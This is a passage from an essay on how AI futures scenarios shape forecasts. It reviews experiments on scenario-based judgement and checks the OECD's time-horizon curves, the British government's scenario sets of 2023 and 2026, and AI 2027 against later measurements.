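The scenarios also didn't reduce overconfidence. The students said how sure they were that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate how much variation each student expected. Only 6 of the 408 estimates were too high. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the noisier ones, but the answers of students who saw only charts implied about 5 for both. For the steadier products, a 90% range based on 5 units would contain the actual demand less than half the time, even if it were centred correctly. Students who had read scenarios did no better on either kind of product, but they rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

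Demand in the experiment had nothing to do with suppliers or reviews, so students who paid attention to the scenarios could only make their forecasts worse. A real manager who hears that a supplier may stop deliveries ought to lower her forecast. The result is therefore poor evidence that informative scenarios do harm. It is better evidence against the idea that a good and a bad scenario balance each other in the reader's mind, since each student seems to have relied on only one.

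### People ignore their own worst case

Newby-Clark and colleagues studied people's predictions about their own work. In the first of five experiments, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete it. They then said when they would finish if everything happened as written, and when they really expected to finish.

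Students who wrote worst-case accounts described finishing most of a day late. When asked what they really expected, the same students predicted they would finish 1.4 days early on average, almost the same as the 1.5 days predicted by those who had written a best case. On average, the students actually finished right at the deadline. A fifth missed it, though none had expected to. The "realistic" accounts were nearly as optimistic as the best cases, with about one problem for every two students, compared with almost six problems in each worst case.

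In the third experiment, students wrote both a best case and a worst case, which is closer to what scenario planners recommend. Their predictions were as optimistic as those of a control group that wrote nothing, whichever case they wrote first. Students finished 0.7 days early on average. Their best cases had them finishing about three days early and their worst cases 0.4 days early, so the worst cases were closer to the actual result than either the best cases or the students' predictions.

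Perhaps they dismissed the worst cases as far-fetched. To test this, the researchers asked 98 students to write stories about filing their tax returns. In the optimistic stories, the students posted the form on 2 April, four weeks early, and in the pessimistic ones on 30 April, the deadline. The researchers told some students to make the story plausible and others to make it implausible. Afterwards, the writers predicted when they would really file. In the last experiment, 98 other students each read one of the stories and predicted when its writer would file.

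| Story | Writer's prediction for themselves | Reader's prediction for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 days early | 24.3 days early |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 days early | 18.8 days early |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 days early | 3.5 days early |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 days early | 9.3 days early |

Writers expected to file earlier after a plausible optimistic story than after an implausible one. Making a pessimistic story plausible had no detectable effect on when they expected to file. But the readers took the pessimistic stories very seriously, even though they knew the writers had been told what kind of story to write. The researchers conclude that people are motivated to dismiss bad news about their own plans, partly because they think they can overcome any obstacle.

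Readers weren't better forecasters, however. The 54 writers whose filing dates the researchers could check filed 12 days early on average, about three days later than they had predicted. People who read an optimistic story were wrong by more than nine days, and people who read a pessimistic one by about seven days in the other direction. The average of all the readers was only about one day out, but this may be only because the midpoint of the two dates in the stories, 14 days early, happened to be close to the true average. The result is therefore limited evidence for asking two separate groups and averaging their answers, although Goodwin and colleagues do suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to independent groups.

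### Asking for surprises

Scenario writers often ask a group for extreme but plausible outcomes, as GO-Science did when it set the ends of its scales for 2030. They ask for "plausible" rather than "probable" outcomes because they hope the word will make people think more broadly. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether it does.

The 264 participants were native English speakers with degrees, recruited online. Each saw a diagram of the causes of British house prices and another of the causes of Covid-19 deaths, along with the figures for August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. A third were told to give "surprising" values, a third "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones.

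People who gave surprising high and low values for house prices put them about £193,000 apart on average, compared with £91,000 for plausible values and £76,000 for probable ones. The median house price at the time was £264,244. For Covid deaths, surprising values again produced the widest ranges, although a few enormous answers pulled up the average, and the plausible and probable ranges did not differ significantly. The complexity of the diagram made no difference to how wide the ranges were.

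As expected, people gave more surprising numbers when asked for them, and the researchers measured the width of the ranges without checking them against what happened. The more useful finding is that participants mostly didn't distinguish "plausible" values from "probable" ones, which Voros's cone treats as separate classes. A team that asks AI experts for plausible extremes may therefore get something closer to the likely range than it intended. It could also ask for surprising values and compare the answers.

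### Why futures seem likelier once somebody spells them out

Imagining a future can make people think it more likely. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election. Their forecasts shifted towards the candidate they imagined winning, even when they didn't want him to win.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting experts' political forecasts, found that working through scenarios could make experts' probabilities inconsistent. In exercises reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts judged the chances of several futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. They then worked through scenarios leading to each one. As they considered more specific possibilities, their probabilities rose until the total exceeded 100%, which is impossible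 for mutually exclusive futures. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this than those who relied on one big idea, although they were generally the better forecasters in his data.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained the mechanism in 1994 with what they called support theory. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

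P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also holds that support tends to grow when somebody unpacks a description into its parts. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

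The same thing could happen with the OECD's four scenarios. Suppose they cover every possibility and each has a support of 1 in an official's mind. When she considers Progress Stalls by itself, she compares it with "anything else". That includes the other three scenarios, but because nobody has spelled them out, its support is only 2 instead of 3. She gives Progress Stalls a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If she judges all four this way, her total is 133%. With only two possibilities, the same two numbers appear in both fractions, so the probabilities must add up to 100%.

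The official could fix the total by dividing each answer by 1.33, which gives 25% each. This doesn't help if some scenarios have had more attention than others. Suppose the writers describe the fastest scenario in three vivid versions and its support rises from 1 to 2. She will then give it 2/5, or 40%, even if she compares all four scenarios at once and makes sure the total is 100%. The forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for slow, moderate and rapid progress add up to 100%, so they avoid the first error, but they may still contain the second.

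Schoemaker's encouraging result and Tetlock's discouraging one could both arise because scenarios make extreme outcomes seem more plausible. When people state a range for a single quantity, the range widens, which helps because most people start with one that is far too narrow. When they give separate probabilities to a list of futures, each probability rises and the total exceeds 100%. Scenarios are therefore most likely to help when people had underrated the extremes, every future gets similar attention, and the probabilities have to add up to 100%. They are likely to do harm if the first estimates were about right, or if only the disaster comes with a detailed story.

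Training may reduce the problem. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues taught some participants to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. In the same lessons, they warned these participants against incoherent scenarios and against probabilities that add up to more than one.

### How people read the cone

People can also misread the diagram that planners use to show a range of futures. Most of the evidence concerns the hurricane cone, which shows where the centre of a storm may go, not how big the storm is. Kenneth Broad and colleagues (2007) studied how people in Florida understood the cone during the 2004 hurricane season. Some focused on the line down the middle, and some took the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger. Both are mistakes because the storm's centre falls outside the forecast circles about a third of the time, and a storm can do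 damage far from its centre.

In an experiment by Ian Ruginski and colleagues (2016), participants looked at several kinds of hurricane map and estimated the damage to an oil platform. Those who saw the cone were more likely to believe that the storm would grow over time, presumably because the cone widens. A map with a bundle of possible tracks made that error less common. But Lace Padilla and colleagues (2017) found that people who saw a bundle expected more damage at a place directly on one of the tracks than at a place just beside it, although the lines are only a sample of the paths the storm might take.

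Readers of the futures cone could make similar mistakes, treating the centre line as the forecast and the edge as the limit of what can happen. Drawing a few separate curves instead, as the OECD team did for its time horizons, avoids a false edge but might lead readers to overlook the outcomes between them. People can also confuse the width of a storm's cone with the size of the storm, but that error probably won't carry over because AI progress has no physical size.

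### How far do the results carry over to AI policy?

Most of these experiments used students, but experts wouldn't necessarily have done differently. Goodwin and colleagues' students had training in forecasting, and Tetlock's participants were specialists. A more serious limitation is that the students read or wrote a few short stories alone, whereas real scenario planners may spend months arguing in groups. Newby-Clark and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to group work or to a formal process like Shell's. Group discussion could correct individual mistakes, but it could also lead everyone to settle on one story.

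The sales experiment is the hardest to apply. Its charts had no trend, so reacting to the last point was always a mistake, but AI has improved for years and a new measurement can be informative. Still, people may react to AI news in a similar way. An official who reads a fast and a slow scenario in the week of an impressive new model may remember mainly the fast one, and after a disappointing launch, mainly the slow one. Asking for her estimates on several dates, without showing her the earlier answers, would be an easy way to guard against this.

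The experiments on assignments and tax returns apply more directly to people who judge their own plans. An AI company that writes a worst case for its own safety programme, or a ministry that tests its own policy, is in the same position as a student with an essay due. It has a stake in the result and believes it can deal with problems as they come up, so it may describe a disaster in detail and leave its schedule unchanged. Outsiders would probably take the worst case more seriously, but they might also overreact to it, as the readers of the tax stories did.

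The biggest gap in the evidence concerns accuracy. Researchers could check estimates of phone sales against the known figure, and could telephone students to ask when they had finished. Nobody can yet check a judgement about AI in 2030, so even if scenarios led officials to give wider ranges, it would take years to find out whether those ranges were more accurate.

Questions about the near future would give an answer sooner. Researchers could randomly divide civil servants into two groups, give one the British scenarios and the other a factual briefing of the same length, and ask both for 80% ranges on figures due within a year or two, such as the share of British firms that use AI. A third group could read scenarios written by a language model. If scenarios help, the ranges from people who read them should contain more of the true figures without being uselessly wide. Derbyshire and colleagues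 calculated that they needed 249 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A workshop with 20 officials would therefore be far too small, and several departments would have to run the trial together.

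## How have earlier AI scenarios held up?

A set of scenarios can fail in two ways, though one scenario not happening isn't evidence against the set. Events can fall outside its range, as they would if AI in 2030 turned out weaker than in the slowest scenario or stronger than in the fastest. The writers can also leave out a possibility that mattered, so that people who planned with the set are unprepared.

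When a scenario gives figures for particular dates, readers can also check whether it got the pace of change right. A scenario that is early or late can still be useful, and the error can show which assumption was wrong while there is still time to replace it. The OECD's curves, the British scenarios of 2023 and *AI 2027* are all old enough to check this way, but none has reached its final date, so the results are provisional.

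### The OECD curves

Hobbs and colleagues drew four curves that start in August 2025 from GPT-5's time horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success. Of two later measurements by METR, one was above all four curves and the other was below them.

| Published by METR | Model | Measured 80% horizon | OECD curves at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 40 minutes on all four |
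| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes | 52 to 64 minutes |

The curve values are calculated from the OECD's rules. If the speed-up in the Progress Accelerates scenario already shortens the first doubling, the highest value for May rises to 72 minutes, which makes little difference.

Claude Opus 4.5 fell below even the Progress Stalls curve, so someone checking that December could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Five months later, Mythos Preview measured almost three times as high as the top curve. Under the OECD's rules, AI would have reached that level in February 2027 if progress accelerated and in April 2027 if it continued.

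The December result depended on the success rate. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, while extrapolating from GPT-5's 137 minutes by the same rules gives about 3 hours 32 minutes. That put the model above every curve, although it was below every curve at the other success rate. METR's error bars were too wide for either result to mean much.

Part of the gap in May comes from a change in the tests. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The new tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If they raised its 80% horizon by the same percentage, the curves should start at 40 minutes, and the highest would reach about 99 minutes in May. Mythos Preview's horizon would then be 1.9 times that of the highest curve, which is just within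 METR's usual margin of error.

Later changes in method add to the doubt. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that analysis choices matter more as AI systems solve more of the available tasks. In March, correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. However, Anthropic already had Mythos-class models in February, when the curves were below 50 minutes. Dating the result by when the model existed would widen the gap.

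A second measurement suggests that the Mythos Preview result wasn't a fluke. GO-Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours at 50% success for February 2026. The OECD's rules give a little over 4 hours for that month, or nearly 7 after the same adjustment for the new tasks. The measurement is again almost twice the adjusted figure.

The curves were probably too low because they all start with a seven-month doubling time. The OECD team varied what would happen after that, but none of its four rules started from METR's faster estimate for the years since 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Nine months at the faster rate would bring the horizon to 2.4 hours from the original starting point, or 3.8 hours from the adjusted one. The measured horizon of 3.1 hours is between the two.

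Adopting the faster rate could cause the opposite mistake. The same post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Companies can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one.

Even so, events remain within the range of the written OECD scenarios. Progress Stalls, as drawn, has held up worst, because even its adjusted ceiling of about 81 minutes is less than half of what METR measured in May. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level than the OECD team assumed, so officials should raise the scenario's starting point before using it.

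Figures from METR's new tests of November 2026 will need another adjustment before anyone can place them on the OECD's chart.

#### Do forecasts of AI usually run slow?

Another recent forecast, about the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning, also seems to have been too cautious. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests an OpenAI model released in September 2026 and puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end is above 7 minutes.

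The year before, forecasters had made the opposite error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that they overestimated how far scores on AI tests would rise in 2025, but argues that this shouldn't change their views much. People can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far away if they doubt that the scores measure the right things. Forecasters in the same survey underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, planners can't correct for the errors with a single adjustment.

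### The British sets of 2023 and 2026

Comparing the two sets from GO-Science shows which parts of the first the office itself thought had aged.

| Scenario of 2023 | Scenario of 2026 | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
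| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

In the second row, the capability score fell from 3 to 1 even though the AI in the scenario became far more capable. In AI Wild West, the systems of 2030 make convincing videos, clone voices and help with everyday tasks. In Open Frontier, they write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The office meant the revised scenario to represent a slowdown, but the slowdown projected in 2026 led to much better AI than the moderate progress projected in 2023.

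The lowest outcome now involves much more capable AI than it did in 2023. Then, it was a system limited to "call and response", answering requests one at a time under human oversight. In AI Disappoints, AI struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use partly autonomous agents. In the lowest outcome of the 2026 set, AI automates many digital tasks and supports scientific discoveries, but struggles with longer, open-ended work.

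By June 2026, GO-Science considered existing systems highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields. The technology had passed the lowest level of capability in the 2023 scenarios more than three years before the period they covered was due to end. A department that had tested a plan only against AI Disappoints had prepared for less capable systems than those that already existed. But the scenario's other problems, such as old computer systems and staff without the right skills, could still hold back adoption.

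The top of the range moved less than the bottom. In 2023 it was a first form of artificial general intelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and can act in the physical world. In 2026 it is AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, and the definition no longer mentions physical action. Some narrowing of the range is expected, because the target date was about seven years away when the office built the first set of scenarios and only four when it published the second. The bottom should also rise as the date approaches if the technology keeps improving, but it rose fast enough to suggest that the 2023 set gave too much weight to disappointing progress.

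#### Turning points that did and didn't happen

The scenarios of 2023 included invented turning points for 2025, which readers can now compare with events.

| Scenario | Turning point imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Delays and inaccurate systems lead to an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis | Annual capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 |
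| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | Leading developers kept building general-purpose systems |
| AI Wild West | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states reaches the world market | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a much cheaper competitor in January, and China now leads in open-weight systems |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new design ends fears that scaling has reached its limit | Training models to reason step by step brought large gains without a wholly new design |

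One turning point happened roughly as described, one happened in part, and two didn't happen. The office has since moved its market crash to 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

The match with AI Wild West shows why a single signpost can mislead. In that scenario, authoritarian states produce competitive systems while capabilities improve only moderately. DeepSeek's release showed that China had become competitive, but the best systems were improving quickly at the time. An official who concluded from the release that AI Wild West was on its way would have misjudged the pace of progress.

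The 2023 report also listed changes expected in nearly every future: leading models would become more capable, a few companies would stay at or near the front, existing harms would get worse, and more online services would use machine learning. These predictions have held up better than the scenarios, though they were also safer. Listing them separately let the office focus its scenarios on questions that were still uncertain.

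### AI 2027

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timeline was close to co-writer Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so it is fair to compare that timeline with the pace of actual events.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its own scenario, *AI 2027*, had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of real progress relative to the story. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, until October, which is a pace of about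 a third.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American developers | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Across all the quantitative predictions, the writers estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66% depending on whether they used means or medians. They did this because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, and they didn't want that subject to dominate. This is a sensible choice, but averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean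 of 75% or a median of 84% from the same evidence.

In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take 32, so this transition would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The writers also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

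They raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026 and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. The period would begin in October 2027 at 70% and in March 2027 at 90%, by the simple calculation. This assumes that a pace measured mostly on revenue, chips and test scores will also apply to AI research done by AI systems, the most disputed part of the scenario.

#### What do people dispute?

The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion at the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* side explained that it doesn't mean uplift was 17% of the predicted level. It compares how fast uplift grew with how fast the story had it growing. (The reply calls this "17% slower", but that would be a pace of 83%, which nobody would call low.)

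Much of the poor grade comes from a wrong starting point. When the writers published the story, they hadn't seen METR's trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The AI Futures Project now thinks that it overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that uplift reached about the estimated level only late in the year. The high starting estimate made progress look slow, so a better way to grade it would be to measure growth from the corrected figure.

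More recent evidence fits the story better. In the story, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate for Anthropic is a speed-up of about 1.7, counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and METR's estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. Still, the prediction that did worst in the first grading no longer looks far off.

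The time horizon has two grades because the writers originally published a graph with an error in it. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that matched the story's dates. A critic could reasonably hold them to the graph that readers saw. The second grade is more relevant for judging the quality of the model.

That second grade will be hard to maintain. In the same model run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Getting there from 3 hours in May would take more than five doublings, or one about every six weeks.

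In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario's writers judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. AI agents did appear in 2025 as personal assistants that few people used, while specialised coding agents spread quickly. But some of these predictions were easy. The writers admit that a passage on how companies train their models was already true when they wrote it. Other predictions are too vague to grade. One reader pointed out that "frequently" updated models could mean new versions every week or every few months. Another objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

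The closeness of the race matters more than a percentage suggests. The committee in *AI 2027* can consider slowing down partly because its company is months ahead. With a lead of two months or less, a pause would probably let a competitor take the lead, so for the story's hopeful ending, companies would have to cooperate much earlier.

The writers also grade themselves, which is awkward, although they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet so that others can check them. Their forecasts have also changed for reasons other than their grades. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, and then the AI Futures Project shortened them early in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tasks.

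#### An older story and a rival forecast

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right, with a few exceptions. The scenario expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but the restrictions came in late 2022 and the Diplomacy win came the same year. The rise in AI propaganda it expected didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. There is also a selection effect, because people remember a five-year-old blog post mainly if it turned out well. The scenario's record is impressive, but a single case is weak evidence of how accurate scenarios are in general.

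*My AI Predictions for 2027* offers a rival, sceptical forecast. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will be "still not meaningfully self-improving". Publishing the forecast in advance was useful, but no one can judge it conclusively until "scary" and "meaningfully" are defined. Some readers might already count METR's finding at Anthropic as meaningful self-improvement, while others would wait for AI that improves itself without people.

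### Can a scenario change what happens?

Checking a scenario is harder if people act on it. If a government heeds a warning and prevents a disaster, the warning will look like a failed prediction. A story about an arms race could encourage one and so appear accurate.

People also easily confuse different degrees of influence. Readers may know a scenario, cite it, or change a decision because of it. The OECD's four scenarios have clearly been cited, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses them. GO-Science released its 2023 set just before the AI Safety Summit, which shows that the office intended the scenarios to inform the summit, but not whether they affected what governments agreed there.

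The American vice-president, JD Vance, indicated in a New York Times interview in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. This is good evidence that the scenario got attention, but weak evidence that it had influence. To show that it changed a policy, a researcher would need something like a policy draft from before Vance read it and a later draft with a change that nothing else explains.

Financial markets offer a quicker test, because prices can react within minutes. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a scenario of an economic crisis brought on by AI. If share prices fall after such a publication, other news that day could be the cause. A stronger test would compare companies named in the scenario with similar companies that it left out. If the named companies' shares fell further within hours, with no separate news about them, the scenario probably had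 an effect. That would show that investors took the scenario seriously, but it wouldn't make the predicted crisis any more likely.
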